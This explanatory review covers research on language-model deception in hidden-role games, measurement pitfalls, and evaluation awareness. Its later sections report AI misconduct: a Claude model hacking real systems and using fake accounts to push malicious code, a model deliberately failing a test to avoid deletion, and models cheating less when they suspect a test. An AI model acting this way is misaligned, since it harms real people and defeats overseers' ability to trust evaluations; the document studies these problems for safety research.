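Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, found much weaker play by five open models in Secret Hitler. The five-player game has three liberals, a fascist and Hitler, who is on the fascist's side. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the pair wins, the president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the other two.

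In Secret Hitler, a fascist policy is weak evidence that the pair who enacted it includes a saboteur. The standard deck has 11 fascist cards and 6 liberal ones, so on the first draw even an honest pair will draw three fascist cards 24% of the time and have to enact one. A pair with one determined saboteur can enact a fascist policy 73% of the time. The first fascist policy therefore only triples the odds that the pair included a saboteur.

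Each model played at least 100 games with four simple programs in the other seats. The last row of the table comes from games between experienced people, mostly with seven players.

| Player | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
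| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| People | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

In Secret Hitler, the models did best as Hitler, whose side wins if the players elect him chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted. Acting like an agreeable member of the liberal team is a good way to get elected, and chatbots tend to be agreeable by default. The programs they played with were also easy to fool. These programs judged players by actions such as the policies they enacted, so the models had little chance to win or lose votes by talking.

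In a separate test, models took over games between people at the decisive final stage. Llama 3.3 70B, which the abstract calls Llama 3.1, voted the same way as the human expert 59.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% for random votes and 86.7% for a program following a popular strategy guide. These figures cover only cases in which the model and the expert had picked a chancellor from the same party. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of skill, since experts may follow the same guide as the program. Qwen 3 32B, the only reasoning model in this test, ran with its reasoning switched off.

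Bauer also measured how long the models' deceptions lasted. After each round, another model read the record and guessed the role of the fascist or Hitler. Early guesses were often "unknown", which counted as a successful deception, so the score was bound to fall as evidence accumulated. The score fell most for the reasoning models, partly because some of their private reasoning appeared in the public chat.

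### Why the two results differ

The age of the models probably explains much of the difference. Bauer's models had at most 70 billion parameters and dated from late 2024 and early 2025, well over a year before GPT-6 Astra. In Patel's ratings, models seven months apart differed by 430 points.

The two studies also used different baselines. Patel compared models only with each other, so a model that beats Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of games might still lose to experienced people, or even to a simple program that follows good rules. Bauer compared models with experts and with rules, but the voting test measured judgement in single decisions and did not require anyone to lie.

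The leaked reasoning points to a third cause, the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested its effect by building Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, with two impostors and six crewmates who could see and move around. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, impostors won 60% of 48 games with one memory and planning setup for the crewmates and 25% with another, a difference of about 260 Elo points. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same change raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%. Impostors that knew only what they could currently see killed no one in ten games.

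Patel's models all used the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain their ranking, although it may have suited some models better than others. Bauer's harness put the reasoning models at a clear disadvantage as deceivers, so their poor concealment scores are weak evidence of how well they could hide a role if the software kept their reasoning private.

### Scoring single statements

A win depends on teammates, luck and the balance of the game, so some researchers score individual statements instead of wins. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf with eight players, including two wolves, a seer and a doctor who could protect someone each night. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The paper does not name the model that played.

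The players were poor at detecting deception. Based on the counts in the paper's table, they flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had marked as deceptive and 44% of those marked as honest. Their overall accuracy was 57% from these counts, although the paper's text gives 52%. A player who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the deception label also covered holding something back, so villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly as many as wolves did (76%). Identifying deceptive statements would therefore hardly have helped anyone find the wolves. The abstract instead gives 31% of turns for wolves, and a total of 7,320 statements where the table has 324. The researchers also conclude that omissions were harder to spot than inventions, but in their table, players flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1%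 of inventions.

Suspicion responded sensibly to events. Average suspicion of the seer fell from 57.2% to 48.5% after the seer revealed what they knew. Suspicion of wolves rose from about 52% to 62% during the game, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. A Gemini model classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, and 2.2% as outright falsehood. Neither type predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games where players ejected more people, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. But those games also had more meetings, which gave impostors more chances to speak.

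Ahn and colleagues found almost the opposite in the same game. In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, about 92% of the verbal deceptions they counted were falsifications. The studies used different models and also categorized deception differently. Ahn and colleagues counted an impostor's accusation of an innocent player as a falsification, and this was the most common verbal deception in their games. A classifier that looks mainly at wording could easily label an accusation such as "Blue has been acting strangely" as vague, even though its purpose is to make others believe something false.

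In the Minecraft games, impostors also deceived through their actions. Winning correlated with how often they avoided witnesses before killing (0.43) and how often they fled afterwards (0.41), but hardly at all with false alibis. Impostors win by killing, and only a player who kills can flee the scene, so these correlations do not show that actions deceive better than words. The planned sacrifice of a teammate, which worked for GPT-6 Astra in Clocktower, appeared once in the 192 games, and the impostors lost that game.

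### How wolves talk

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for verbal signs of a wolf in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Players with special roles talk differently from others, whichever side they are on. A simple classifier distinguished villagers with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, so the researchers compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers.

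Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing doubt, so the two roles can't be separated on a single scale of confidence. Wolves also seemed more emotional, but nearly all of this difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence", which evaluates a claim and need not express any feeling. Human raters, who weren't told the speakers' roles, found that wolves defended themselves at greater length and did more to present themselves as trustworthy.

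Five language models then guessed a speaker's side from one statement, after seeing two labelled examples of each role by the same model. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models were detecting roles rather than lies, since a wolf can make a true statement and a villager can be mistaken. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, so these figures cannot be compared with the 54% that people average at detecting lies.

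### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) concluded that models deceive better than people in games with secret roles. The researchers ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o and compared them with 28 games between people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read the daytime conversations without being told the roles and tried to name the two mafia members.

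| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by chance | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by chance | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The detector did slightly worse on the games between models, but this is too little evidence to support the conclusion. The percentages come from 111 partial transcripts of the GPT-4o games and 87 of the human ones, with each game counted up to four times at different stages. Even if these transcripts were independent, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. In the few games that reached a fourth day, the detector found the models more often than the people.

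The models' conversations also differed greatly from people's. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for people, and the models sent nearly four times as many messages. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not confuse the detector, because it did better with more days of conversation. But later days also add votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the extra talk did not. Another possible explanation is that copies of GPT-4o all sound alike, which would make the mafia hard to find even if they were not especially good liars.

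In Bauer's comparison, people played Secret Hitler more cautiously than models did. They approved 53.1% of proposed governments, while the models approved between 54.9% and 94.8%. Human games lasted 12.9 rounds on average and the models' games about eight, although the human games had more players, which may explain some of the difference. People and models did not play each other in Bauer's study or in Kao and colleagues' study, and Patel's games had no human players.

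### Skill at lying and skill at detecting lies

*WOLF* hypothesises that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. The wolves won 70 of its 100 games and the villagers won 10, with no winner in the rest. A high win rate doesn't show that the wolves lied well, because Werewolf can favour them even when nobody is persuasive. With two wolves among eight players, the wolves would win about 77% of games if the players exiled a random survivor each time and the seer and doctor had no effect.

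Comparing models with each other avoids this problem, because the rules favour the same side for all of them. Ahn and colleagues had 12 models play each other in both roles over 1,152 games. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. General ability, such as keeping track of the game and carrying out a plan, could raise both win rates.

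Some models may be better at one side than the other. Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has pairs of models play each game twice with the teams swapped. At one point its top two models had almost equal ratings, but Kimi K2.6 had won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro had won 88% as good and 58% as evil. They had played only 34 and 26 matches, so these differences are weak evidence.

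### Choosing to deceive

In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), players choose whether to be deceivers, whereas the rules assign that role in all the games above. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators try to complete the mission and identify defectors, while defectors try to sabotage it undetected. The researchers set the scoring so that, by their calculation, defecting would earn somewhat more points on average. They gave the same game ten stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company, and tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier.

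Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. Most of the other models cooperated between 69% and 89% of the time. The story could affect cooperation as much as the choice of model did. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated in the insurance version but only 12% of the time in a version about policing. Claude cooperated in at least 98% of missions in eight of the ten stories, but only 76% in the fantasy quest, which most resembles an ordinary game.

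Frequent defection did not bring success. Gemini defected in most missions and ranked near the bottom overall, while Claude ranked first. Claude was also the most successful saboteur when it did defect, although it may have defected mainly when sabotage was likely to work. Models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be better at sabotage, in line with the results from Among Us. Gemini had the best accusation score, but only cooperators' accusations counted, so its score is based on the minority of missions in which it cooperated.

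The researchers also tested versions of the open models that other people had altered so that they would not refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. As a group, the altered models relied more on direct falsehoods and omissions and were worse at achieving their goals.

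## What behaviour in a game shows about behaviour elsewhere

In *LieCraft*, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to sabotage four missions out of five. A company thinking of using the model as a purchasing agent might conclude that it would also cheat suppliers. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model behaved this way in the game.
2. The measurement is sound, so the result doesn't depend on an accident of wording, sampling or scoring.
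3. The game resembles purchasing in the respects that matter, such as what a lie can gain and whom it harms.
4. The model would treat real suppliers as it treated the other players.

Researchers can usually check the first premise against a record of the moves, but different patterns of play can produce the same summary of that record. A cooperation rate of 50% could come from a model that chooses at random, from one that alternates, or from a group in which half the copies always cooperate and half never do.

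### Samples, judges and ideal opponents

If a model tells no lies in 100 independent runs, its true rate of lying could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of telling no lies in 100 runs. At that rate, it would lie in about 30,000 of a million conversations. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero adds almost no evidence, since the model gives the same reply each time.

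Many studies use a second model to judge which messages are deceptive. Suppose a model lies in 5% of its messages, and the judge flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest messages. The reported rate will be

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%,

and two thirds of the flagged messages will be honest. For a model that lies in 15% of its messages, the same judge would report 22%. The true difference of ten points shrinks only to eight, so comparisons between models can survive a mediocre judge better than the rates themselves do. This fits what happened when two judges scored the same bargaining agents: they ranked the experiments almost identically but disagreed about how many sellers had lied outright. Comparisons fail too if the judge reads one model's style better than another's. Scoring programs can also fail, like the decoder that made GPT-5.5's precise intervals look uninformative.

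Benchmarks that assume an ideal opponent can penalise good play. For example, a poker model may lose marks for adjusting to an opponent who always bets. The right benchmark depends on how the model will be used. A company whose agent buys from ordinary sellers needs to know how well it does against them, but if people will probe the agent for weaknesses, the company should care more about how easily it can be exploited.

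### The same choice in other words

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour under one description of a game predicts its behaviour under another. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, changing the story but not the payoffs, and varied the amounts at stake under each description. They fitted a formula to predict a model's choices from those amounts, using some of the descriptions, and then applied it to a description they had left out. They measured the discrepancy as the total variation distance between this formula's predictions and those of a formula fitted directly to the left-out description.

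| Game | What the player decides | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Two-action games | Which of two actions to take | About 0.20 |
| Guessing game | Which number to name | About 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money when the other player can refuse | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How to split money when the other player can't refuse | 0.525 |
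| Trust | How much to hand to someone who may return some | 0.525 |

The averages cover GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models. Behaviour carried over well when the choice was mostly arithmetic and badly when it involved fairness or trust.

These distances are upper limits and can exaggerate how much the choices changed. If one formula always predicted a gift of 41 and the other a gift of 44, the distance could be 1. The researchers also checked how much better they could predict choices if they knew which description the model had read. Knowing the description explained, on average, only another 7.6% of the variation when models answered directly and 3.4% when they reasoned first. However, this check could miss a description that changed how strongly a model responded to the stakes.

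Asking the models to reason reduced the average discrepancy from 0.373 to 0.326. The discrepancy fell by 80% in the two-action games but rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, perhaps because the models relied more on the story when they reasoned about fairness. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played only three of the games, and its discrepancy was 0.049 in both the lottery and the two-action games. None of these models is recent, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

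Paraphrasing a dilemma may affect models' choices less than replacing its story, as Dong and colleagues did. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 dilemmas but kept their stories, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in four models' choices.

The type of behaviour a model shows may also be more stable than its frequency. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), small models worked as agents in public service scenarios, and each showed the same general type of behaviour under every rewording, but the rates varied widely. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, none with one rewording and all with another.

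### When the story changes the game

It can sometimes be reasonable for a player to respond to the story around a game, because the story can affect what the player should expect from the others. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games. Describing the game as sharing between friends instead of as business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, even though the payoffs were the same.

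Take a stag hunt, in which each player earns 5 if both cooperate and a player who cooperates alone earns nothing. A defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. If p is the probability that the other player will cooperate, cooperating is better when

5p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

When the best move depends on what the other player does, someone who expects 60% of friends but only 30% of business rivals to cooperate can have good reason to play differently with each. That reason doesn't apply in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A model that cooperates only with "friends" there is responding to something other than its own payoff.

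The language of the prompt can also affect how models play. According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models were most likely to defect in every round when the prompt was in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. With English and Chinese prompts, they more often repeated a move that worked and changed one that didn't. The languages ranked in much the same order for Claude, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. The paper suggests that the models picked up cultural patterns from their training text, but they may also have understood the rules less well in some languages.

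*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether a model understands a game before they interpret how it plays. In its simulated race between AI developers, some prompts spelled out the arithmetic for the current round without changing the rules. This altered only 3.3% of first-round decisions, but play diverged more in later rounds. In one test, the model answered 17.2% of questions about the final scoring correctly, so its moves were weak evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

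### What messages change

Small models can also be unstable from one round to the next. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play four two-player games for ten rounds, under six different stories. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action between consecutive rounds 94.4% of the time. A player who cooperates with a fixed probability p, independently in each round, changes action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half. Qwen was therefore alternating, even in a game where cooperating always gave a higher payoff. The researchers note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action in the prompt would produce this pattern.

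When the players could exchange one-sentence messages before each round, the four models' average switching rate fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Most of the drop came from Qwen and Granite 3.3 8B. Messages made play less stable in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all of them in stories about social life or teams.

To find out why messages helped, the researchers replayed recorded games with different text in place of the message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text lowered the rate by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed the text to the partner. For Falcon 3 7B, unrelated text worked as well as the real message. Some of the apparent benefit of communication therefore came just from having more text in the prompt.

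Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had already found that communication made models' behaviour more stable in the prisoner's dilemma, under several prompt wordings and at temperature zero. These small models may therefore look more erratic in a game without communication than they would be in a job where agents talk to each other. Neither study tested larger models or reasoning models.

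### Games and jobs

A lie in Werewolf breaks no rule and the other players expect it, so it is weak evidence that a model would lie to a supplier who expects honest answers. Price bargaining falls in between. Many people accept that a buyer will hide the most he would pay, but would consider it fraud to invent a safety certificate. A study that counts both as deception groups a tolerated practice with a serious one.

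A model may also play a familiar game well because its training text contains the answer. Lore and Heydari gave their models the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma without naming the game, but a model might still recognise it from the payoffs. Newly generated games reduce this problem further.

Most games also state the payoffs and tell players when to speak, which is rare in real work. Shi (2026) removed both in *The Structure of Deception*. Four GPT-5.4 agents gathered food and water for a settlement over ten rounds and could send messages or stay silent. Shi compared each message with what its sender had discovered, and used a model to judge whether the agents' private plans showed intent to mislead.

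| Agents' goals | Messages that were deceptive | Turns with planned deception |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 29% | 5% |
| Mixed | 19% | 10% |
| Competing | 22% | 25% |

The agents with shared goals were the most deceptive by the first measure and the least by the second. Competing agents usually carried out their plans by saying nothing, which a count of false messages can't detect. The agents with shared goals seldom planned their false claims, and some of those claims may have been mistakes. False claims became more common as supplies ran low. Shi attributes this to pressure, but by then the agents also had more events to keep track of, which could have led to more mistakes.

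In the games where models had to announce an action, most planned deceptions were false announcements. Shi concludes that a deception rate describes the combination of the model, its goals and the rules of communication, so researchers should report all three.

Comparing studies is harder still because researchers use different terms and tests. Shi describes four largely separate research communities, which study factual errors, excessive agreement with users, unfaithful explanations and strategic deception. Of 50 benchmarks, all tested for invented content, but only 18% tested for withholding information. Three covered true but misleading statements, though not as their main subject. Differences in definition can affect results more than differences in behaviour do. For example, the two studies of Among Us described earlier classed 2% and 92% of deceptions as outright falsehoods.

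### Ability and inclination

The rate at which a model succeeds in deceiving others is the product of two quantities:

P(deceives) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

A model that tries to deceive 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts has the same rate of successful deception, 9%, as one that tries 90% of the time and succeeds in 10% of attempts. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model lies seldom but skilfully or often but clumsily.

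Games that assign a deceptive role fix the first factor, the probability that the model tries to deceive, near 1, so they measure ability. Shi objects that researchers often read the results of such games as evidence of inclination. To measure inclination, an experiment has to let the model choose whether to deceive, offer an honest way to do well, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. *LieCraft* does much of this by letting players choose their side. Taylor and Bergen compare messages that could influence an opponent with messages that could not, which is a useful control for mistakes.

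Tests of what a model chooses to do and tests of what it is able to do are hard to interpret separately. A model that never lies when free to choose may be honest, or it may not see how a lie would help. Instructing the same model to lie in the same game can distinguish these explanations. Ability tests assume that the model is trying, so their results also depend on what it chooses to do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

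### The role-play objection

Suppose a prompt tells a model to play a ruthless car dealer, and the model lies about a car's rust. The lie still misleads anyone who relies on it, even if it belongs to the character, like an actor's lines, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave as itself. Unlike a theatre audience, which knows it is watching a play, a buyer dealing with an online agent may not know what role its prompt describes.

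A model's behaviour in a game is limited evidence of its honesty in other roles. But a model that misbehaves only in games could still cause harm, because it can mistake real people for part of an exercise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

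Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was fictional can't easily explain those cases. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that nobody is real.

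Sometimes the evaluators give the model the false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems after evaluators told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, though in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into an outside system.

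### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from one that believes it is doing real work. Evaluators measure this suspicion in several ways. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes figures from the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2. Forkast reports tests of OpenAI models by the evaluator Apollo Research, and IAPS cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by AISI.

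| Model | What evaluators measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts in which internal signs of suspicion were linked to a choice | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% |
| GPT-5.5, a test version | Samples in which the model mentioned an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations the model correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed its suspicion | 2.3% |

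The two rows for Opus 4.6 show why a model not mentioning suspicion is poor evidence that it has none. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol could also mean either that the model was less suspicious or that it mentioned its suspicion less.

Several results suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this quick test on a single task as very tentative.

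If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and only in runs where it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in 0.02/0.57, or 3.5%, of the rest. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the rate is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common suspicion is but says little about how much it changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

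Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted their success rates in opposite directions.

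In games, a model's belief about what researchers are measuring may matter more than whether it suspects a test, since a game of Werewolf is plainly artificial. A model may bluff freely if it thinks they are measuring skill and hold back if it thinks they are measuring honesty. A model's beliefs about a test also make it hard to interpret better behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the hacking exercise. The competing explanations are improved training and awareness of the test.

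OpenAI tries to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes anonymised conversations with an earlier model, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. The method suits a single reply better than a negotiation, because once the new model makes a different offer, the record no longer shows how the other side would have answered, and researchers have to simulate its response.
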